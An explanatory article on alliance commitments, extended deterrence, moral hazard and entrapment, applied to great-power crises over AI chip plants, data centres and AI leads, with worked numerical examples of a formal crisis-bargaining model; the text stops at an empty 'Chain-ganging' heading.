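# Third-party security commitments and stability in AI-related crises between great powers

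## What a third-party commitment is and how AI enters

A third-party security commitment is a promise by a state outside a dispute to help one side if the dispute turns violent or coercive. Governments make such promises in formal military alliances and, less formally, in speeches, policy statements or private assurances. States usually make these commitments to prevent a war, but scholars of international relations have long disagreed about whether they do, because a country that feels protected may also behave less carefully. Artificial intelligence (AI) bears on this debate in a new way because a few places make the chips and house the computers that advanced AI needs, and several of those places rely on another country for their defence.

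In a hypothetical crisis, a mid-sized country has a plant that makes most of the world's best AI chips. A large neighbour that has lost access to those chips demands a guaranteed share of them and begins naval exercises outside the country's port. A distant power, whose technology companies buy most of the plant's output, has promised to help if the neighbour attacks. The distant power is the defender, the country with the plant is the ally, and the neighbour is the challenger. If the defender and the challenger are both great powers, a dispute over one plant can become a confrontation between them.

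Deterrence means discouraging an action by threatening a costly response. When the threat protects another state, it is called extended deterrence. Here it succeeds if the challenger's leaders leave the plant alone because they believe the defender's fleet would come. Persuading them is hard. The political scientist Benson points out in *Constructing International Security* that few people doubt a government will defend its own country, but it is much less obvious that it will fight for another when it could safely stay out.

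Now suppose that the ally's government, confident of rescue, cancels the neighbour's last remaining chip contracts and seizes one of its patrol boats. It is taking more risk because someone else would bear part of the harm, which economists call moral hazard. If the neighbour retaliates and the defender ends up in a war it would rather have avoided, the ally has entrapped it. *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* (Priebe, Rooney and colleagues, 2021), a study for the research organisation RAND, uses "entrapment" more narrowly, only for wars in which the commitment itself emboldened the ally. Its broader term, "entanglement", also covers wars the defender fights to protect its reputation or because it has come to treat the ally's interests as its own.

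The ally, by contrast, fears abandonment, in which the defender fails to give help that it promised or was expected to give. The defender might, for example, respond to a missile attack on the ally with only a statement of concern. *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder, 1984) describes the two fears as a trade-off. A defender that moves closer to reassure its ally increases its own risk of entrapment, while one that keeps its distance leaves the ally fearing abandonment.

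Crisis stability differs from deterrence. *Crisis Stability in the Twenty-First Century* (Fink, 2019) defines it as a state in which the parties to a confrontation have no incentive to strike first or escalate. Suppose the defender's ships need ten days to reach the port. In peacetime, the prospect of their arrival may deter the challenger. Once a crisis has begun and the ships have sailed, the same promise gives the challenger a reason to act before they arrive. Fink also argues that the routine steps armed forces take to prepare for a possible war can work against the diplomacy meant to prevent it.

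### The four dimensions of scope

Benson argues that the common description of states as either committed or not hides most of what governments negotiate. Governments vary both the condition that triggers a promise and the obligation that follows. Of 259 alliances that states formed between 1816 and 2000 to deter threats to a member, he counts 74 that promised defence unconditionally, 139 that required help only if an outsider started the fighting, and 46 that created no automatic duty to intervene. About seven in ten therefore limited the commitment in some way.

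For crises over AI it is useful to divide the scope of a commitment into four dimensions. Applied to the invented chip plant, a narrow and a wide choice on each might look like this:

| Dimension | Narrow choice | Wide choice |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Foreign troops land on the ally's soil | Any serious coercion, including a blockade, a cyberattack on the plant or a cut-off of exports it depends on |
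| Help owed | Consultation, or a shipment of arms | Troops and ships, together with chips, AI models and intelligence data |
| Coverage | The ally's home territory | Home territory, outlying islands, and factories and data centres that its companies run abroad |
| Certainty | The defender decides when the time comes | The defender must intervene automatically |

Conditional and unconditional commitments differ in what triggers them. A conditional commitment obliges the defender to help only if someone attacks the ally, not if the ally starts the fight. An unconditional commitment has no such restriction. Benson's example of a narrow trigger is Britain's 1912 undertaking to protect Belgium, under which Britain would wait until France or Germany had attacked the other. His example of a wide trigger is the Soviet Union's 1948 alliance with Romania against Germany, which did not tie intervention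 to any particular event. A conditional commitment works only if the defender can tell who started the conflict. This is fairly easy with an invasion, much harder with a cyberattack that ruins a month of chip production, and harder still if the ally had already imposed an export ban that the challenger calls the first attack.

A defender's commitment can require anything from holding a meeting to sending an army. Benson doubts that a powerful state could keep to a cap on its help, even if it set one out of caution, because once it is in a war it has strong reasons to win. AI gives a defender more ways to help without fighting. The defender can send chips, give the ally's armed forces access to its models or share data for the ally's targeting, and each of these may matter a good deal.

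The 1954 treaty between the United States and the Chinese Nationalist government on Taiwan shows how much can depend on which territory a commitment covers. The United States agreed to defend Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores. It made no firm promise to defend Quemoy and the other small islands just off the Chinese mainland, which Mao Zedong's forces were shelling, and left any "other territories" to later mutual agreement. According to Benson, members of the Eisenhower administration feared that the Nationalist leader, Chiang Kai-shek, could use a firm guarantee of those islands to pull the United States into a war on the mainland. Both sides started skirmishes there, and the fighting was difficult to monitor, so it would have been hard to tell who was to blame.

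The remaining dimension is certainty. A defender practises strategic ambiguity when it deliberately leaves unclear whether it would intervene, an approach Secretary of State John Foster Dulles called "deterrence by uncertainty". Benson models this as a promise to intervene with a probability below one. In practice, a treaty may leave the decision to a body whose verdict nobody can know in advance. Strategic ambiguity differs from a bluff because the defender openly keeps the choice rather than pretending to have resolve it lacks.

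### Why compute matters and who supplies it

Compute means the chips, servers and data centres on which developers train and run AI. Armed forces already depend on it. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, an analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, describes how the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which combines Palantir's data software with Anthropic's Claude model, helped American planners select more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours in February 2026. In tests, 20 people using the system matched a cell of 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. At its peak, the campaign against Iran used about 20 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) a day, as much as some 80,000 heavy civilian users. A military that fights this way needs compute roughly as it needs fuel. Späth also expects population to matter less to national power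 as AI takes over more work in factories and laboratories. That claim is broader and less certain, but the military dependence is enough to give states reason to threaten or protect compute.

The supply of AI chips depends on a short chain of firms. Companies such as Nvidia and AMD design the chips but do not make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC does most of the fabrication, which is the printing of circuits onto silicon wafers. A 2021 estimate put its share of the most advanced chips at 92%. Almost all the lithography machines that do the printing come from one Dutch firm, ASML. Packaging then joins the finished processor to stacks of fast memory, another specialised step that few companies can perform at scale. Operators install the chips by the thousand in data centres, along with the power and cooling they need.

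These steps are concentrated largely because they require accumulated skill, which money alone cannot buy quickly. ASML's machines rely on decades of research and proprietary software. Späth reports that former ASML engineers in Shenzhen have reverse-engineered the most advanced type, though as of June 2026 it was unclear whether their version fully worked. Countries also depend on one another. ASML needs American components, so the US government can press the Dutch government to refuse export licences for China. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which the electronics industry needs.

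Data centres are only slightly more widely spread than chipmaking. Measured by the performance of computing clusters, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union around 5%, according to figures Späth cites. Private companies owned 80% of the global total in 2025, up from 40% in 2019. This matters for alliances because a government may promise to protect or supply computing capacity that a firm owns.

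Much of the compute supply chain lies in countries with American security ties. The Netherlands belongs to NATO, South Korea has a defence treaty with the United States, and Taiwan has the best-known ambiguous commitment. A threat to the supply of compute is therefore quite likely to raise the question of what the United States has promised to do.

### Four kinds of AI-related crisis

The most familiar danger is a crisis over a place where chips are made, most obviously Taiwan. The challenger may want the territory for reasons much older than AI, but the factories change how much losing them would hurt everyone else, and so perhaps how willing the defender is to fight.

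A crisis over data centres on a partner's soil is different because the land belongs to the partner but many of the servers belong to the defender's own firms. A challenger could therefore hurt the defender there without touching its homeland. Abu Dhabi, for instance, plans a campus that will eventually draw five gigawatts and host several American cloud companies. The problem is no longer theoretical, since strikes hit data centres in the Gulf in 2026. Researchers had already looked to nuclear strategy for an answer. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of ideas borrowed from the nuclear field, describes a 2022 proposal by Baum and colleagues that credible threats of retaliation for attacks on essential AI infrastructure could let rival AI powers coexist fairly peacefully.

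A defender that supplies an ally with military AI, such as targeting software or autonomous drones it helped to build, can also be drawn into a conflict that has nothing to do with chips. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) warns that autonomous systems in such wars could misidentify a target or fire on a great power's forces, and that shared surveillance and intelligence could deepen a patron's involvement. But it argues that help a patron can plausibly deny lets the patron keep its distance from the war. Global Security Review's *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* proposes that allies agree on a common, tested procedure for halting any autonomous system in a combined force, whichever country owns it.

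Crises can also arise over one power's lead in AI itself, even when no territory is in dispute. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes the fear behind them, which is that an early lead could speed the development of still better systems, shift the balance of power quickly and eventually undermine other states' nuclear and conventional deterrents. A rival that believes this has a motive for preventive war or for preventive sabotage, meaning an operation to disable the leader's project before it yields a decisive advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to exploit such an advantage, and finds this hard when adversaries are already sure of the worst but more promising when they are uncertain. Promises to allies fit this kind of crisis awkwardly, because a defence pact is usually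 triggered by an attack, and training a powerful model is not an attack on anyone.

A real crisis may combine these kinds. For example, a government could blockade a chipmaking island mainly because it fears its rival's lead in AI, and the defender would then have to judge which kind of crisis it faced.

### Whose behaviour changes more

Most disputes among writers on alliances rest on whether a promise changes the challenger's behaviour more than the ally's. A commitment makes war less likely only if it lowers the chance that the challenger starts one by more than it raises the chance that the ally provokes one. Even then, the defender's entry makes any war that does break out bigger, so a promise could reduce the number of wars and still increase the expected damage.

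Advocates of firm commitments think these affect the challenger much more than the ally. Those who fear entrapment focus on the ally and the defender tied to it. Others, including Benson, hope to avoid choosing between deterring the challenger and restraining the ally by writing terms that make both hesitate. Snyder explained that this is difficult because a firm, explicit commitment gives the defender more leverage over the adversary, while a weak, ambiguous one gives it more bargaining power over the ally.

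Third-party commitments can also have unexpected effects. *Alliances and Conflict, or Conflict and Alliances?* (Campbell 2019) reviews research in which an alliance restrains the protected state, because the defender can threaten to stay out if that state refuses to compromise. It also reviews work finding that a new alliance may alarm the challenger and set off an arms race. A promise might therefore calm the protected state and provoke the challenger, the opposite of what moral hazard and deterrence would predict.

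Hardly any research has examined this question directly in a case involving AI. Kempkey and colleagues observe that research on advanced AI and war has focused almost exclusively on conflict between great powers, with little attention to the smaller wars that might draw them in. Their own work comes closest to filling this gap. They judge it somewhat likely that AI will make proxy wars and alliance entrapment more dangerous, but acknowledge that the increase may be small. They rely heavily on evidence from the Cold War, when dozens of proxy conflicts produced no direct war between the superpowers. Earlier work addressed other questions. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) examined the obstacles that AI creates for joint operations and shared decisions, and described even those as unexplored.

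Most of the evidence therefore has to come from disputes over land, armies and nuclear weapons. Some of it should apply easily to AI, such as evidence that protection tempts a government to take risks. Other parts are less certain to apply. For example, an army that captures a province can usually hold and use it, but a captured chip plant would still need foreign machines, spare parts and engineers willing to work there.

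## The case that firm commitments prevent war

A government considering an attack on a protected state has to estimate how much it would lose in a war, whether the defender would intervene, and whether the protected state would fight. Advocates of firm commitments think a clear promise discourages an attack on all three counts. The defender's forces raise the challenger's expected losses. A pledge made in advance reduces doubt about whether the defender would intervene, which might otherwise tempt the challenger to attack. And a protected state that expects help has more reason to resist, so the challenger can no longer rely on threats alone.

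Much of the argument depends on the ally's willingness to resist. In the hypothetical crisis over a chip plant, the neighbour would much rather receive its share of the chips without a fight. Its threat works mainly because the ally may give in. Once the ally expects enough help to refuse, the threat can only lead to war, which the neighbour may not want. In that case the ally's boldness, which worries writers on entrapment, would keep the peace. *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts* (Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay 2013) models this argument formally and shows when it holds and when it fails. It assumes that everyone believes the promise, but establishing that belief is the main difficulty in practice.

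### How a defender makes its promise believable

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1950s and 1960s that a government could make a promise to fight for another country more believable by tying its hands, which means making the promise impossible or very damaging to break. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, lists Schelling's methods, which include alliance treaties, small forces on the ally's soil, deliberate risks of accidental war, and machines that retaliate automatically. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes tying hands from sinking costs. A leader ties her hands by creating a penalty that she will suffer only if she backs down, such as the anger of voters who heard her make the promise. She sinks costs by spending money beforehand, for example on mobilising troops.

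Public pledges constrain a leader only if voters care about them, and there is fairly good evidence that they do. *How membership in the North Atlantic Treaty Organization transforms public support* reports an experiment on 14,000 voters in 13 NATO countries. Each voter read about a hypothetical Russian attack on Bosnia, Finland, Georgia or Sweden, and the researchers randomly varied whether the victim belonged to NATO. In every country, voters were far more willing to use force for a given state when it was described as a member. Party politics can also affect support for an ally. In *Alliance Commitment in an Era of Partisan Polarization* (2023), American voters backed South Korea even at the risk of casualties or economic costs when the question was neutral, but cues aimed at their party identity shifted their views considerably. A challenger might therefore reasonably discount a pledge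 if the electorate is divided.

Private assurances are harder to believe because voters don't hear them. *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States* (Trager 2024) identifies when they can still carry information. The defender's interests must be close enough to the ally's, and the promise must raise the chance of conflict by emboldening the ally more than it lowers that chance by deterring the adversary. If a private promise only made war less likely, a government with no intention of fighting would make it too, so nobody would learn anything from it. A stronger defender can also make war more likely, because its private promises stop being informative, and this complicates the case for firm commitments.

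Stationed forces are the most visible proof of commitment. Schelling asked what the 7,000 American troops in West Berlin could do against the Red Army, and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." He expected their deaths to force Washington to fight. *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) disputes this. Soviet and East German archives contain no plan to invade West Berlin, so the garrison had no attack to deter. Military deaths also don't reliably create a demand for war. German submarines attacked two American destroyers in October 1941, killing 126 men, and President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021) identifies two reasons voters might want to escalate after such deaths: concern for the country's reputation and a desire for revenge. Surveys have found these effects to be weak or limited to particular circumstances.

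*The Truth About Tripwires* argues that forces deter when they are large enough to change who would win, or how quickly. Its best evidence comes from Korea. When Kim Il Sung asked Stalin in March 1949 to support an invasion of the South, Stalin asked how many American troops were there. Kim said up to 20,000, beside a South Korean army of about 60,000, and Stalin declined. By September no more than 2,400 Americans remained. Stalin approved the invasion the following April, on the understanding that it would be "quick and speedy" and leave the Americans no time to react. Soviet and Chinese officials privately dismissed Secretary of State Dean Acheson's January 1950 speech as a smokescreen, although many people have blamed the invasion on it because it seemed to leave South Korea outside the American defence perimeter. The withdrawal was not Stalin's only reason, since he also saw political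 gains in a war, but he appears to have worried more about whether the Americans could help the South in time than about whether they would want to.

Permanent garrisons may not be the best way to meet that concern. The Stimson Center's *Fast Deployments Deter Better Than Bases* cites research finding that permanent American deployments had little effect on deterrence. *The Truth About Tripwires* is partly compatible with this view, since it accepts that a smaller force may be enough if others nearby can arrive before the attacker has won. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* gives some theoretical support for large commitments. It models forces that both send a signal and affect the fighting, and finds that peace may require a bigger military commitment than war does. Between nuclear powers, though, a larger force adds a danger, because conventional deployments affect both the local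 balance and the risk of nuclear war, as *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* treats them.

A defender's commitment is easier to believe if its ally's defeat would hurt it badly, for example by cutting off most of its AI processors. Feng (2025), an undergraduate honours thesis but one of the few formal treatments of a third party's commitment in a crisis over AI, models this situation for China, Taiwan and the United States. In the model, when nobody knows how valuable the chip industry will become, the defender can tell its ally honestly in private whether it would fight, but its public statements are unreliable because it uses them to influence the outcome. War involving all three becomes more likely as the industry's expected value rises, until the value is so high that the challenger would rather placate the others than risk losing everything.

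In a second version of Feng's model, only the ally knows what the industry is worth. The ally refuses low offers even when the industry is worth little, to get the defender to intervene, so the defender learns nothing from the refusals and relies on what it already believed. A stake in the ally's factories may therefore make the defender's promise more believable but also give the ally a reason to exaggerate that stake.

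Reiter's more basic objection is that governments seldom bind themselves at all, because they fear being stuck in the wrong war more than they value being believed. By his account, every alliance since 1945 contains language flexible enough to let a member stay out of a war without violating the agreement, and no state has given a computer the power to start a war, even though the idea has been around since Schelling. This weakens the claim that promises remove all doubt, but it does not necessarily defeat the case for deterrence. Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014), in *Signaling Alliance Commitments*, found that between 1950 and 2000 formal alliances with nuclear states carried significant deterrent benefits, while stationing nuclear weapons on the ally's territory added nothing to them. If Reiter is right about the treaties, a promise can deter without being binding, so long as the challenger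 thinks help is likely enough.

### The crisis game

Benson and his co-authors compare an alliance to an insurance policy. Some old treaties specified how much help an ally would send. In 1656 Brandenburg promised France 2,400 men and 600 horses if France came under attack, and France promised 5,000 men, 1,200 horses and artillery in return.

At the centre of their model is a short game between a challenger and an ally. The challenger moves first and either leaves the ally alone or threatens it. If it makes a threat, the ally gives in or fights. The authors set the value of undisturbed peace at 1 for the ally and 0 for the challenger, which gives these outcomes:

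| Outcome | Challenger receives | Ally receives |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 1 |
| Threat, and the ally gives in | x | 1 − x |
| Threat, and the ally fights | p − k | 1 − p − c + θ |

Here x is the stakes, or what the ally loses by giving in. In the chip example, this is the value of the share of output that the neighbour demands. The challenger wins a war with probability p and bears a cost k if it fights. The ally's cost of war is c, which only the ally knows, although the challenger knows how likely each possible value is. The aid that the defender gives if the ally fights is θ. In the basic version, this aid helps the ally bear the cost of the war but doesn't change its chances of winning.

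The ally fights when war is better for it than giving in, so when 1 − p − c + θ is greater than 1 − x. Rearranged, the condition is

c < x − p + θ.

A larger demand, a weaker challenger, and more aid each make the ally more willing to fight. The effect of aid is the moral hazard, because when θ is above zero, some allies fight wars they would otherwise have avoided.

The challenger cannot observe c, but it can work out the probability that the ally will fight, written F. It makes a threat when its expected gain is positive:

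F(p − k) + (1 − F)x > 0.

With probability F the threat leads to war and the challenger gets p − k. Otherwise the ally gives in and the challenger gets x. Aid affects the challenger's decision only by changing F. If k is larger than p, the challenger loses from war on average, and a high enough F will deter it. If p is larger than k, the challenger gains whether the ally fights or gives in, so no value of F will deter it. Benson and colleagues call a target "large" when it would face a threat without aid but some amount of aid would prevent one. "Deterrable" is a clearer word, because a small country can be "large" in this sense if attacking it would do the challenger enough harm.

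### Why too little aid can be worse than none

To illustrate with invented numbers that are not from the paper, suppose p is 0.4, k is 0.6 and x is 0.5, and the ally's cost of war is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. War is then worth −0.2 to the challenger on average, and the ally fights with probability 0.1 + θ.

| Aid if the ally fights (θ) | Chance the ally would fight | Challenger's expected gain from a threat | Crises that end in war | Defender's average payment per crisis |
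|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.43 | 10% | 0 |
| 0.3 | 40% | 0.22 | 40% | 0.12 |
| 0.6 | 70% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.42 |
| 0.65 | 75% | −0.025 | 0% | 0 |

With no aid, the challenger threatens and the ally usually gives in, so only one crisis in ten leads to war. Aid of 0.3 makes the ally more likely to fight, but the challenger still gains by threatening, so war follows in 40% of crises. With aid of 0.6, war follows in 70%. Once F exceeds 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.714, the challenger makes no threat and there is no war. This requires aid of more than about 0.614. The defender's burden also rises up to that level of aid and then drops to zero, because the defender never has to honour a promise that deters the challenger.

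Now suppose that war reduces the challenger's payoff by only 0.3. Fighting is then worth +0.1 to it on average, so it makes a threat no matter what the defender promises. Aid of 0.3 again raises the share of crises that end in war from 10% to 40%. Aid of 0.6 raises it to 70% and aid of 0.9 to 100%, with no point at which more aid starts to reduce it. A challenger that can attack with little loss to itself, perhaps by sabotaging an AI project, is in roughly this position.

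In both cases, a modest promise does more harm than no promise, because it gives the ally enough support to refuse the challenger but not enough to deter the challenger. A government that compromises between those urging a full guarantee and those urging none could therefore choose the most dangerous policy.

A small margin doesn't protect against misjudging the challenger either. Suppose the defender thinks k, which measures how much the challenger minds fighting, is 0.6, and promises 0.65, slightly more than it believes necessary. If k is really 0.5, deterrence requires about 0.733, so the challenger goes ahead and 75% of crises end in war. That error of 0.1 turns the safest row of the table into the worst. Firm commitments are therefore safest with a wide margin, but the defender's public may find such a large promise hard to accept.

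The exact percentages depend on the invented numbers, but other models also produce effects that change direction. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) used a different bargaining game and found that the probability of conflict does not always fall as conflict becomes more costly.

### Which alliances states would form

The full model adds an earlier stage in which two possible targets of the same challenger negotiate over how much aid to promise each other. Neither knows yet which of them will face the crisis or how much a war would harm it. They take turns making offers, and the crisis could begin at any point before they agree.

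If threats to both partners can be deterred, the partners agree at once, and each promises the other enough to prevent any threat, so neither has to act on its promise. Benson and colleagues call the result a deterrence surplus, since the partners keep what they would otherwise have lost by fighting or giving in. This is the strongest form of the case for firm commitments, because there is no war when moral hazard is as great as the partners can make it.

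If neither is deterrable, they form no alliance. Aid would only lead each to fight wars in which it loses more than it saves, and its partner would bear part of the loss. In the example with k at 0.3, an ally that receives aid of 0.3 gains 0.075 per crisis, which is less than the 0.12 its partner loses.

Two partners reach an agreement when promised support can deter an attack on one of them but not on the other. The first state always obtains enough support to be safe. The second can promise that support freely because it will never have to deliver it, and it demands real help in return. When a crisis looks imminent, the amount of help it can obtain grows with the challenger's chance of beating either partner.

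The authors use this to explain the Franco-Russian alliance of 1893. Russia expected the alliance alone to deter Germany from attacking it. France remained at risk, especially over Alsace-Lorraine, and bargained hard for specific commitments. It obtained a promise of 700,000 to 800,000 Russian troops, about half of Russia's army, and offered 1.3 million of its own. Historians have wondered why the terms favoured France, which seemed to need the alliance more. In the model, Russia accepted them in return for its own safety. But the authors fitted this explanation to a single case whose outcome they knew, so the case illustrates the model more than it tests it. Germany also declared war on Russia in August 1914, despite the deterrence Russia had expected from the alliance.

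These results are somewhat at odds with the warning about half-measures. In the model, well-informed partners never choose a promise too small to deter a challenger who could be deterred, because both would gain by raising it. If governments do make such promises, the explanation must lie outside the model. The defender may have misjudged the challenger, been unable to get a larger promise through its legislature, or wanted to restrain the ally, which it has no reason to do in the model. A great power protecting a chipmaking state also differs from the paired states because it may not be in danger of attack itself. It would make a promise because of its stake in the ally's industry or its standing with other allies, and the model includes neither.

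### Aid that changes who wins

The basic game leaves out the effect of the defender's forces on the battlefield, which seems to have worried Stalin in 1949. In an extension, aid also reduces the challenger's chance of victory. A challenger that would gain from war against an ally fighting alone may lose if that ally receives aid, so an alliance can deter attacks on some states that no amount of cost-sharing could protect. Two states may find an alliance worthwhile even if it cannot deter attacks on either of them, provided that the aid improves the recipient's chances by more than it costs the sender.

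Sharing the ally's costs alone could not deter the earlier challenger, whose cost of war is only 0.3. But if the defender's help also cut the challenger's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.2, war would be worth −0.1 to it, and a further 0.53 or so in shared costs would be enough to deter it. Improving the ally's odds alone would not be enough, because an ally that dreads war may give in even when it would probably win.

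This can help a government choose what kind of support to give an ally. Money and replacement equipment mainly make the ally willing to fight. Troops, air defences and good targeting data also make the challenger less likely to succeed, and they can deter opponents that money cannot. *The Truth About Tripwires* uses history to argue for larger deployments and reaches much the same conclusion.

### Relaxing the assumptions

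The model's results depend on several simplifications, including the assumption that the defender always keeps its promise. In an earlier draft, Benson and colleagues defend this assumption as the hard case for their argument, since fear of moral hazard is greatest when nobody doubts that help will come. If a promise can keep the peace even then, the result is more striking. That is fair, but doubt can also leave the challenger and the ally with different expectations about whether the defender will help, in addition to weakening the promise.

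The promise of 0.65 that deterred the first challenger, whose k is 0.6, prevents war if both sides believe it. If both expect only half the promised aid to arrive, war follows in about 43% of crises. War is most likely when the ally fully believes the promise but the challenger assumes that the ally has doubts. The challenger then makes its threat because it expects the ally to give in more often than not, and war follows 75% of the time. Reassuring an ally in private while staying vague in public could produce this mismatch. A public pledge has the advantage that both governments hear the same words, even if they interpret them differently.

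Fixed stakes are a bigger simplification. In the model the challenger demands x or nothing, whereas a real government that expects resistance can ask for less. The neighbour could ask for a tenth of the plant's output instead of half. If the challenger can choose the demand that suits it best, the same invented numbers give a demand of 0.6 without aid, and 20% of crises end in war. Aid of 0.3 lowers the demand to 0.45 and raises the share of wars to 35%. Aid of 0.6 lowers the demand to 0.3, and half of the crises end in war. Weak promises do less damage than in the basic game, but threats stop only when aid reaches about 0.71 instead of 0.614, so the promise of 0.65 no longer deters.

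Yuen (2009), in *Target Concessions in the Shadow of Intervention*, asked why states with outside support so often make concessions, when theories of moral hazard predict that they will stand firm. The usual explanation had been that they do not trust the defender. In Yuen's model they may concede even when intervention is certain, because the defender's presence deters larger demands and conceding the smaller ones is better than fighting. Benson and his co-authors add that this happens in her model when the ally's own costs of war are sufficiently high. A chipmaking state with a single irreplaceable plant would seem to fit that description. It might let the neighbour buy a limited quota of chips and keep control of the plant, in which case its protector would have prevented a war but not every concession.

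The defender can also encourage such a settlement. In the model of *To Concede or to Resist?* (2014), the challenger chooses its demand and the defender can recommend that the ally accept it. An ally that values the alliance highly may do so, and the alliance then restrains both sides. But bargaining does not always reduce the danger. In *Changing capabilities, uncertainty, and the risk of war in crisis bargaining* (2012), Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay modeled bargaining in which one country proposes a division and the other accepts it or fights. Greater power makes a country more demanding or more reluctant to accept an offer, but its opponent also adjusts. Benson and colleagues point out that these reactions can have opposite effects on the risk of war, so knowing that an ally has become stronger is not enough to determine whether war has become more or less likely.

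The most important restriction is that the ally cannot start the war. It can only respond to a threat, and if the challenger makes none, the crisis ends. With more freedom, a protected ally might choose to fight. Its payoff from war with aid is 1 − p − c + θ, which exceeds its payoff from undisturbed peace whenever c is below θ − p. With the promise of 0.65 and the original p of 0.4, this holds for every ally whose cost of war is below 0.25. A promise big enough to deter the challenger would therefore give one ally in four a reason to provoke a war, if it could do so and still collect the aid. A conditional commitment is meant to remove that incentive.

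## The case that commitments draw states into war

Critics of firm commitments worry that an ally could start a war and still receive the defender's help, but their case does not depend on reckless allies. Snyder argued that even a cautious defender has a problem, because supporting an ally can make it less willing to compromise, much as conceding to an opponent can encourage it to ask for more. The defender can restrain its ally by threatening to stay out of a war, but a frightened ally may look for another protector.

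The dilemma can arise even if nobody wants a war. In Snyder's basic model, no state is aggressive, but none can be sure what the others intend, all are about equally strong, and armies move too fast for anyone to form an alliance once fighting begins. States therefore seek allies in peacetime, and the resulting blocs alarm one another. He thought this described much of how European alliances formed between 1870 and 1939. Peh, Park and Paik (2026) explain that in unequal alliances the weaker state usually worries more about abandonment because it needs the alliance more, while the stronger state worries more about entrapment because it has less at stake in its partner's quarrels.

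Some American critics therefore favour fewer commitments abroad. The think tank Defense Priorities, for example, argues that many allies could handle much or all of their own defence, and that the United States could drop commitments without harming its vital interests.

### The trade-off as a sequence of moves

In the crisis game of Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay, the defender's help always arrives. Zagare and Kilgour (2006), in *The Deterrence-Versus-Restraint Dilemma in Extended Deterrence*, let the defender choose. Their game runs as follows:

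1. The challenger makes a demand of the ally or leaves things as they are.
2. The ally gives in, which ends the crisis, or stands firm.
3. If the ally stands firm, the defender supports it or stays out.
4. With the defender's support behind the ally, the challenger backs down or fights. Without that support the ally has to give in, and it then decides whether to stay with the defender or break with it.

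A stronger promise makes the challenger less likely to make a demand, but it also makes the ally more likely to stand firm if a demand comes. A weaker promise makes the ally more willing to compromise but the challenger more likely to press. By the time the defender has to act, the ally has already rejected the outcome that would have ended the crisis with little harm to the defender. The defender must then either risk a war or accept a public humiliation that may also lose it the ally.

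### Four routes to war

Arguments about entrapment often conflate four ways a promise can lead to war. These differ in who takes the decisive step, so a remedy for one may not work for another. The writers cited here were writing about armies and territory, and the applications to chips and computing power are inferences from their reasoning.

A government that expects rescue can provoke a rival to try to win concessions, such as territory, that it could not win alone. Benson and colleagues mention a parallel in civil wars, where Kuperman found evidence from Bosnia and Kosovo that the prospect of humanitarian intervention can encourage rebellions, to which the state then responds with force. Defense Priorities warns of a similar risk with "quasi-allies", which the United States supports militarily and politically but has no obligation to defend. Their leaders may wrongly believe that they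 have American protection and so neglect their defences or provoke a neighbour. A chip-producing ally could provoke a rival without using military force, for instance by cutting off the rival's supply of processors during a dispute over fishing grounds.

**The ally refuses a compromise.** An ally can also bring on a war by rejecting a settlement it would have accepted alone. A key result of Benson's theory in *Evidence of Moral Hazard in Military Alliances* (2012) is that leaders bargain more aggressively when they expect a third party to help if talks fail. The standard example is Germany's "blank check" to Austria-Hungary in 1914, which Zagare and Kilgour say weakened Austria's interest in a political settlement with Serbia. An earlier alliance between the same two countries had the opposite effect. Germany promised to defend Austria-Hungary in 1879 partly to encourage it to settle its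 Balkan dispute with Russia, and by 1881 the three empires belonged to a single league. In a chip dispute, an ally that expects help might refuse to sell the challenger even a fixed quota of chips, because the sale would reduce its leverage.

The political scientist Rauchhaus objects that a bolder ally is not enough to explain a war, because the challenger ought to notice and back down. Benson and colleagues agree, and their model depends on that reaction. Anyone who blames a war on moral hazard therefore has to explain why the challenger did not back down. It may have misjudged how much help the ally expected, or it may have preferred fighting to retreat.

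**A defender may fight to protect its reputation or its alliances, even if its ally has done nothing rash.** Lind (2016), in *Article Review 52*, notes that American officials thought a good deal about Europe and Japan when deciding whether to fight in Korea in 1950. The National Security Council argued that failing to draw the line would discredit containment and make it harder to maintain alliances in Western Europe. Lind also cites Press's research on the Cuban missile crisis, which concludes that the Kennedy administration risked war mainly because it thought inaction would destroy its credibility over Berlin. She argues that scholars who look for wars a government fought against its national interest will miss such cases, because by then its leaders have come to see the alliance itself as a national interest. Priebe and colleagues found that such motives contributed to several American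 wars, although they knew of no case in which an emboldened ally had entrapped the United States in one.

A defender that depends on an ally's chips has further reasons to fight. It would want to keep its supplier, and it might also worry about losing the cooperation of other countries in the supply chain. If the United States abandoned a chipmaking partner, the Dutch and South Korean governments might question whether to keep restricting their own sales to China for Washington's sake.

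**The challenger feels encircled and strikes early.** Snyder describes an "insecurity spiral", in which each side's efforts to protect itself alarm the other and prompt a similar response. Before 1914 the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, understood that Germany felt surrounded as Britain, France and Russia tightened their ties. By Snyder's account he could do little about it, because he might have lost his partners if he had conciliated Germany. A state that fears losing access to advanced chips could reason similarly. If its rivals' data centres are growing while its own hardware ages, it may conclude that it will never again be as strong relative to them. A promise that excludes wars the ally starts would do little to calm such a challenger, because the challenger fears gradual decline more than an attack.

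### Chain-ganging

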